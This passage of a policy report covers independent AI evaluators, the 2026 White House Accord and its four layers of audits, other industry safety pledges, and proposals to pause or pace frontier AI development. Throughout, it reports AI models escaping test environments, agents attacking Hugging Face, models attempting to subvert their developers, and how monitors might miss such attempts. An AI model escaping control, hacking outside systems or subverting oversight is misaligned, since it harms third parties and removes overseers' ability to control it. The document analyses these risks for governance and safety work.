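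Working with several companies reduces that pressure. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could still work at OpenAI. Anthropic also has other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. If reports are right that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, Goodfire made a sensible choice by that standard.

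The size of the teams is harder to defend. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about half a person-year of work. Apollo's team at OpenAI will do the equivalent of two person-years, but it has to assess a developer whose agents can do much more in that time. Teams this small have to choose a few questions and rely on the company's staff to tell them where to look.

Larger teams would create more opportunities for leaks. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably ask for stronger security before sharing more.

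Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Doing so openly would be embarrassing, and rivals would probably think the company had something to hide. It would be easier to keep the evaluators but refuse more of their requests. Anthropic could make it harder to reduce access by describing the arrangement in the framework it must publish and follow under California's SB 53. It could still amend the framework, but would have to publish its reasons.

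Critics say METR lacks authority, and METR has said it never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it was important for third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access.

### Checking a company without an agreed standard

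Even an evaluator with complete independence and legal powers would have trouble deciding what to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that people are talking about verifying and auditing AI companies too early. She explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them.

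A bank supervisor can check a bank's capital against a required minimum, but no comparable measure exists for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra finds most companies' safety claims too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, investigating important questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible.

Apollo puts more emphasis on checking claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what developers say about their own safety. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims:

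- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Someone with only the finished model could test the second claim reasonably well, but would need inside access to examine training or internal use. These claims are more specific than a general assurance that a model is safe, but they still leave open how much evidence is enough.

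Suppose OpenAI's models completed 10 million internal tasks, and Apollo carefully checked a random 10,000 of them without finding any attempt at subversion. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 attempts in total. Apollo could search more efficiently by concentrating on cases that a monitor flagged as suspicious, but it would then depend on that monitor. A standard would have to specify how thoroughly to search and how reliable the monitor must be.

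Cotra expects published evidence to help create such standards. Companies could learn one another's methods in enough detail to copy them, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could take part in the debate. Published evidence would also let readers judge the evaluators.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a company manages its risks well. A strict evaluator and a lenient one would both approve 95 percent of well-run companies, but the strict one would approve 20 percent of badly run companies and the lenient one 70 percent. Approval from the strict evaluator would raise the reader's estimate to 95 percent, while approval from the lenient one would raise it only to about 84 percent. Without seeing the evidence behind the report, the reader can't easily tell which kind of evaluator wrote it.

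Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came close to this ideal, even though the investigators did not publish all their methods. She thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's research-speed assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell much further short because of Anthropic's redactions.

An evaluator that works at several companies could help even when it can't publish everything. In the assurance game, each developer takes care if it is confident enough that its rival will. METR could review confidential evidence from both Anthropic and OpenAI and tell each whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing technical secrets. Both companies would have to agree to this and trust METR's judgment. The arrangement would also leave out some important competitors. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies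 it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but no Chinese developer.

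## The White House Accord of September 2026 and the pledges that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms with the evaluators now working inside them. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies jointly promised that each company would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump also signed. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

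The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. It followed a series of accidents in which AI models got out of test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the signatories had disclosed such incidents, and that Anthropic had disclosed four. Several chief executives had called for slower AI development, but the accord sets no limit on its pace.

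### Following one fault through the four layers

Each company promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Large companies already check their accounts in a similar way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm examines the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process.

A developer might test its models' hacking skills on computers that should have no internet connection. If an engineer adds new machines and accidentally leaves a connection open, a model could break into another company's systems. The break-in wouldn't set off an alarm if the software that watches for suspicious network traffic didn't cover the new machines.

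The first layer is the company's own controls. They should monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. If the company tests every new machine's connection before using it, it will catch the fault at this layer. But each company chooses its own controls, and this one may not have thought of that test.

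In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The team could find the fault by comparing a list of the company's machines with those the software monitors. Suppose the repair would stop all testing for a week just before a major release, and the manager in charge wants to wait. The company has promised to "empower" the team, but the accord leaves open whether the team can stop the tests over the manager's objection. This worry is realistic, because on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

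The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An outsider might notice the unmonitored machines. But if the company never planned to monitor them, the software is working as intended, and the auditor could truthfully report that it passed. A good auditor would mention the gap anyway, though the accord doesn't empower the auditor to stop the tests or require them to warn anyone outside the company.

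The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This layer has the most authority because a board can overrule a chief executive. If a report reaches the committee and the directors understand it, they can order a fix, but they have no deadline for doing so, and outsiders may never learn whether they did.

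A board committee does not guarantee safety. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had an independent safety committee that can delay releases, but the company's agents still attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who repeatedly defied him.

Four layers of protection work much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of catching a fault, together they catch about 94 percent. But all four may depend on the same records, and if 30 percent of faults leave no trace there, the layers together catch only about 66 percent. An outsider who attacks the monitoring system directly, as METR staff did at Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore adds more protection than one who only reads the company's logs.

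The layers are best suited to honest mistakes, which a company usually wants to fix once it knows about them. They do less to prevent deliberate corner-cutting. In the game from the first section, companies are deterred from cutting corners by the chance that somebody able to penalize them will find out, and reports that stay inside the company barely change that chance.

### What the accord leaves out

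The accord has no penalties, no enforcer, no criteria for the audits and, in its September form, no dates. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will also write and revise most of the rules.

The missing criteria weaken the third layer in particular. An accountant checks a company's books against published accounting standards, and in the US a public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An AI auditor under the accord has no such standards or inspector. One auditor might spend six months trying to get past a developer's defenses while another spends a week reading a different developer's policies, and both developers could say they had kept the promise.

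Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train AI models, sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, and had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed. A signatory that delays a release to fix a fault could lose customers to any of these companies.

In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It began work that month with a 120-day time limit and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It also warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*,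 so it can't fine a company that ignores it.

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has stronger powers than the task force. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in their technology. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC would have a fairly simple deception case. But Ferguson doesn't have to bring one, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense.

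The task force could also lead to a permanent enforcer. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. Clayton knows the model from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises it. An AI version could supply the missing penalty, but only if companies had to belong to it to operate. If they could leave at will, it would have little more power than the Frontier Model Forum has now.

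### The December deadlines

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the first time. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced it on the list of companies. The White House published the schedule that evening, and Stan (2026) sets it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
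| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 (a target) | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Reports differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, while the Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself nonbinding. The second description fits the facts better, because the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, and LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

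Many important details are still missing. Each company must hire its auditor by December 31, but the audit itself has no deadline. The controls must cover "critical areas", which nobody has defined, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The controls also have no deadline for being fully in operation, and the schedule doesn't call for anyone to publish an audit.

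The order of the dates is slightly odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards. The auditors could use that month to help write better standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to design. US law bars the auditors of listed companies from designing a client's financial systems for much the same reason.

The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. This should make it easier for the companies to agree on common standards, since their experts already share information there. It also puts an industry-run body between the companies and the officials who are supposed to check on them. Microsoft helped found the Forum, so it may have some influence on the standards without having signed the accord.

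OpenAI has the clearest claim to have met one deadline early. It says its November agreements with METR and three other outside assessors fulfill its commitment under the accord. Anthropic could say much the same about the METR team it has hosted since October. Whether either arrangement counts depends partly on a change of wording. The September text called for an "auditor or evaluator", while the December schedule mentions only an auditor, and METR has previously said it never meant to claim it had audited anyone. METR also examined AI agents inside Google and Meta in early 2026, but that pilot ended months before the accord.

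An outside assessor is only one of the five items. Showing that a company had done all five would also require evidence of its standards and its board committee's work, which the public usually can't see. No company could have missed a deadline by early December, because the first was still weeks away.

The dates make parts of the accord much easier to check. On January 1, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that can't name one will have missed the deadline. It will take much longer to find out whether the auditors are any good. A late company would probably suffer little beyond bad press, as xAI did when it missed its own deadline in 2025.

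### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more pledges followed within about ten weeks of the accord. On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which about 50 people joined by video. Ten companies signed the call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

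The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting down their models. Macron listed three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement.

The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, which weakens even the promise about shutdowns. Two companies might both be able to turn off a model within a minute, but one might do so as soon as the model entered another company's systems, and the other only after it had caused serious damage. With a shared limit, both would know when to act. Governments had planned at Seoul in 2024 to agree on such limits by February 2025, but the Paris signatories still had none 21 months after that date.

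The Dumfries House Principles came in early December, after two months of negotiation. The talks began when King Charles invited people from the AI industry and elsewhere to a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The principles are much broader than the accord. Developers promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control, and to protect the environment. Other principles cover prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

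| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six large US companies | Ten, from OpenAI to smaller European and Asian developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others |
| Governments | President Trump signed | Six countries, not including the US or China | King Charles convened the talks |
| Main promises | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Safe, honest AI under human control, and care for the environment |
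| Who checks | An auditor the company hires | Outside testers | Nobody named in reports of the principles |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed all three pledges. Signing all of them may show real commitment, but it doesn't make any of the promises easier to enforce, and a company with several overlapping pledges can choose to talk about whichever one it has kept. Microsoft stayed out of the accord but promised in Paris to allow outside testing. Google and Nvidia signed the accord but did not make the Paris promise.

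The Dumfries House Principles would be the hardest of the three to check, because reasonable people could study the same company at length and still disagree about whether it had been prudent. By contrast, an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, and could in principle watch it shut down a model.

### Does the accord make a law less likely?

Speed is one of the accord's main advantages. The companies signed it less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and its first deadlines come about three months after that. By comparison, Europe's first technical standard under the AI Act took about three and a half years. Musk and OpenAI, who have fought each other in court, also both signed the accord. Even a short list of shared expectations can help in an assurance problem, where each developer is willing to be careful if the others are.

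Supporters can also point to the signatories' statement in the accord that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." California's SB 53 did something similar when it turned the voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. A legislator who wants to require independent audits can now quote six companies that have called them critical to a safe future.

The opposing argument is that companies and officials can use the accord to show that no law is needed. Basu says the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thinks Sacks was treating the job as done. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

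On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill on mandatory reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate then left Washington until after the November elections.

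This striking coincidence is weak evidence that the accord stopped the bill. A single objection would have blocked the bill on any other day too, and the failure doesn't show how most senators would have voted. A separate effort had already stalled. Early that morning, before the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had no agreement on an AI safety bill and would not bring one to a committee vote before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the delay. News of the coming summit could have made senators less eager to compromise, but neither report gives any sign of this.

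A rough calculation shows how far the accord could lower the chance of legislation before it did more harm than good. If Congress would otherwise have a 40 percent chance of passing a law that halves serious AI accidents, the expected reduction without the accord is 20 percent. With the accord, accidents would fall by 50 percent if the law passes and, by assumption, by 10 percent if it doesn't. The accord then does more good than harm as long as the chance of a law stays above 25 percent. If the companies do so little that the accord alone reduces accidents by only 2 percent, that chance has to stay above about 38 percent, so even a small loss of political will would outweigh the benefit.

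Democrats will control the new Congress from January, and Warner has said he will keep pushing his bill. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all proposed ways to regulate AI. Gates wants a separate AI regulator. Legislators could keep the accord's four layers and add what it lacks, such as a public agency that writes the audit criteria, receives the auditors' reports and fines companies that ignore them. By early February, legislators will know whether the six companies met their own deadlines.

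## Agreements to pause or slow development together

The White House Accord leaves its signatories free to develop AI as fast as they like. Several people have designed schemes in which developers would slow down together instead.

### Two early designs

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter because it worried that companies would race through the last stage of building AGI without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

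A leading AI developer has less reason to cut back on safety if its closest rival joins its side. But OpenAI, which promised to help a safety-conscious leader, would have to decide for itself whether a leader qualified, and saying yes could cost it billions of dollars. The promise also didn't oblige the leader to slow down once it had help. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which nobody has to give up the race. It has five steps:

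1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
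5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step gives developers less reason to hide a failed test. Under an ordinary company framework, a developer that reports one has to stop while its rivals continue. Here, rivals with similar models have to stop too. But a company with weaker models can keep working, so a leader that is six months ahead and pauses for four months could have its lead cut to two.

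A shared trigger also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 5 percent chance of failing. The chance of at least one unnecessary pause that year is 64 percent. If the failure rate is 0.5 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be very high for this reason, but a higher threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous model. They leave open where to set it, and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause.

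They describe four versions of the scheme, each of which fixes a weakness in the one before it.

| Version | Weakness it removes | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure | Silence about what to do after a failed test | No developer can count on the others |
| Developers agree in advance to pause together | Uncertainty about what the others have promised | Each developer may still grade its own models |
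| One auditor tests every member's models | The chance to hide a failed test | A developer can refuse to join |
| The law requires tests and pauses | Freedom to stay out | The law may not reach foreign developers |

In the game from the first section, the mutual agreement makes each developer more confident that the others will take care, the auditor makes violations more likely to be detected, and the law adds a penalty. A contract could add a smaller penalty without a law, because members could sue any member that broke it.

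In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 experts thought AGI developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. None of the four versions of this idea was in operation three years later.

### From pausing to pacing

By 2026 the debate had moved from pausing AI development to pacing it, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares this to flattening a curve. Developers would go faster when security and society's defenses were strong, and slower when they were weak. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets opponents attack proposals that supporters never made.

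In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate pause.

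Critics responded within days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and of naivety about China. Others asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The signatories cited competition as the reason. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for companies to coordinate, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

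Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) gave two reasons for acting soon. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

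Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

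Dario Amodei's competitors endorsed the plan within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals was possible, though some might not agree to it (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

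Endorsements like these can help if each developer would prefer to slow down as long as the others do (a stag hunt), but not if each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma). Musk, Altman and Hassabis also didn't commit to a particular speed that day, so each could keep his word while continuing much as before.

### The law Amodei proposed in November

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a US law:

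- **Risk assessments:** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
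- **Pacing the frontier:** The law would govern the overall speed of development.

The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. This power is close to the legal version of coordinated pausing. It would also cover models that a company never sells, which some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover.

Amodei wants the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026).

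The speed limit, the most specific proposal, would make a company wait after training a model before using it in research on future models' capabilities. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. If a company finished training a model on March 1, a 60-day wait would last until April 30. In the meantime, the company could sell access to the model, and researchers could keep working with the previous one.

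Because that work continues, the delay is smaller than it looks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

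Both forecasts are highly uncertain, and they use the same group's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But by these estimates, the waiting period alone would provide much less than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would help. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, or the law could also limit something else.

### What should the rule limit?

A week after the July statement, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared four options for the US government.

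| What the rule limits | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on stronger models | Companies must use all their computing power to serve customers | Simple to enforce | Only a stopgap |
| Computing power for research | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Auditors can measure it | Buys most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak |
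| Models used in AI research | Models must be at least nine months old | Delays the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | Companies slow down only where it makes them safer | Depends on subjective estimates |

Auditors would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project's rule on published safety research would therefore let companies use that 25 percent however they like, as long as they publish almost all of the code and results. A company that used it to improve its models' capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

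Companies could try to evade the limit on research computing by having a customer generate training data for them. To prevent this, they would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data. Auditors with inside access would check that they complied.

A limit on risk is attractive because it directly restricts what everyone cares about. A developer could move faster by choosing a safer design, whereas a computing limit applies equally to careful and careless research. But a risk of 1 percent a month is far from safe. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project suggested that figure as a level of risk the US might achieve without China's cooperation, compared with a hypothetical 75 percent at full speed.

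In that post, the group called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but by November it favored a different approach for the time being. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes rules that require a developer to convince auditors that a model is safe. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure could turn the auditors' approval into a formality. He also argues that developers who start slowing down only once a model is dangerous would be too late to stop safely.

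The group's alternative is a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

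If the government capped the percentage of computing power that companies could use for capabilities research, it would have to keep lowering the cap as they bought more computers. Suppose a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. A 15 percent cap would cut the research to less than a quarter of its original computing power, but if the company's total computing power tripled every year, the research would be back to its original level in about 16 months.

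Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, judging by Lifland's account of their disagreement. In August, Mowshowitz was also most interested in the risk-based option, though he acknowledged it was harder to implement. For an agreement between rivals, the computing cap is clearly easier to verify. An auditor can establish that a company used 22 percent instead of 15, while two honest experts could disagree about whether its monthly risk was 0.5 percent or 5 percent.

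### What companies say they have slowed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described slowing some of their own work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model and a short waiting period.

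| Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release | Two weeks, after which some work resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 19 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

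Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and temporarily paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The pretraining delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Google DeepMind and SpaceX are not known to have announced similar delays, although Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's plan.

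OpenAI's slowdown came close to testing its promise to halt development at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The company said Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI tightened its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had launched the model by mid-September, and Altman said the pause would affect later releases.

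Senator Bernie Sanders thought the companies' own promises required more of them. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, he quoted pledges by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause, and told the companies to keep their word. The Anthropic pledge dated from 2023, and the company had dropped it in February.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company slowed down for safety. Some commentators quoted by 刘 pointed out that a developer could cite safety to hide a disappointing training run. Anthropic's waiting period should be easier to check, because METR's staff inside the company have access to its internal tools. But Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and can end the experiment whenever it likes.

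Critics also doubt that the delays are long enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14 days for each of six generations of models would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock, who assume that research continues, estimate 37 days. Lifland thinks the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

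Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and his critics are measuring different effects, since a six-week delay could lose Anthropic a large part of its lead but barely change when the world gets dangerous AI.

### How much time a lead can buy

To see how far a group of leading companies can slow down before a rival catches up, suppose they are nine months ahead and agree to go at half speed, so every step takes twice as long. The rival refuses and continues at full speed.

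Suppose the leaders start nine months ahead and slow to half speed while the rival continues at full speed. Measured in months of full-speed progress from the rival's starting point, the leaders are at 9 + t/2 after t months and the rival is at t. The rival catches up when 9 + t/2 = t, which happens after 18 months. The leaders make nine months' worth of full-speed progress in that time, so the slowdown gives them nine extra months to make it.

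Going even slower doesn't increase the extra time. If the lead is L months and the leaders go at a fraction s of full speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. The leaders would have needed only sL/(1 − s) months to make the same progress at full speed. The difference is

L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s) = L.

| Leaders' speed | Months until the rival catches up | Months the same progress would take at full speed | Extra months |
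|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half speed | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 81 | 9 |

Speed still matters because it determines when the leaders use their extra time. In a complete pause, they use it all on today's models. In a milder slowdown, they spread it over later models, which may be more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the time for the later models.

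The calculation assumes the leaders all slow down together and are willing to use up their whole lead. It also assumes that, without the slowdown, the rival would follow the same path nine months behind, and that it doesn't react to the slowdown. Progress can be uneven, as long as both sides would speed up at the same points on that path.

The rival might slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. If the leaders' slowdown cut the rival's pace to 75 percent of full speed, the rival would need 36 months to catch up, and the leaders would gain 18 extra months instead of nine. If the rival responded by investing more and speeding up, the leaders would gain less than nine months.

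The same arithmetic explains why companies want an agreement. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay by only two months on its own before it loses its lead. If all the American companies slow down together, they can delay by as much as their lead over the nearest foreign company.

### Why competitors need legal advice before slowing down

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

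Under antitrust law, an agreement to delay new models or limit research could look like an agreement to limit output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big US carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. Companies therefore can't expect a court to excuse them just because they think competition is dangerous.

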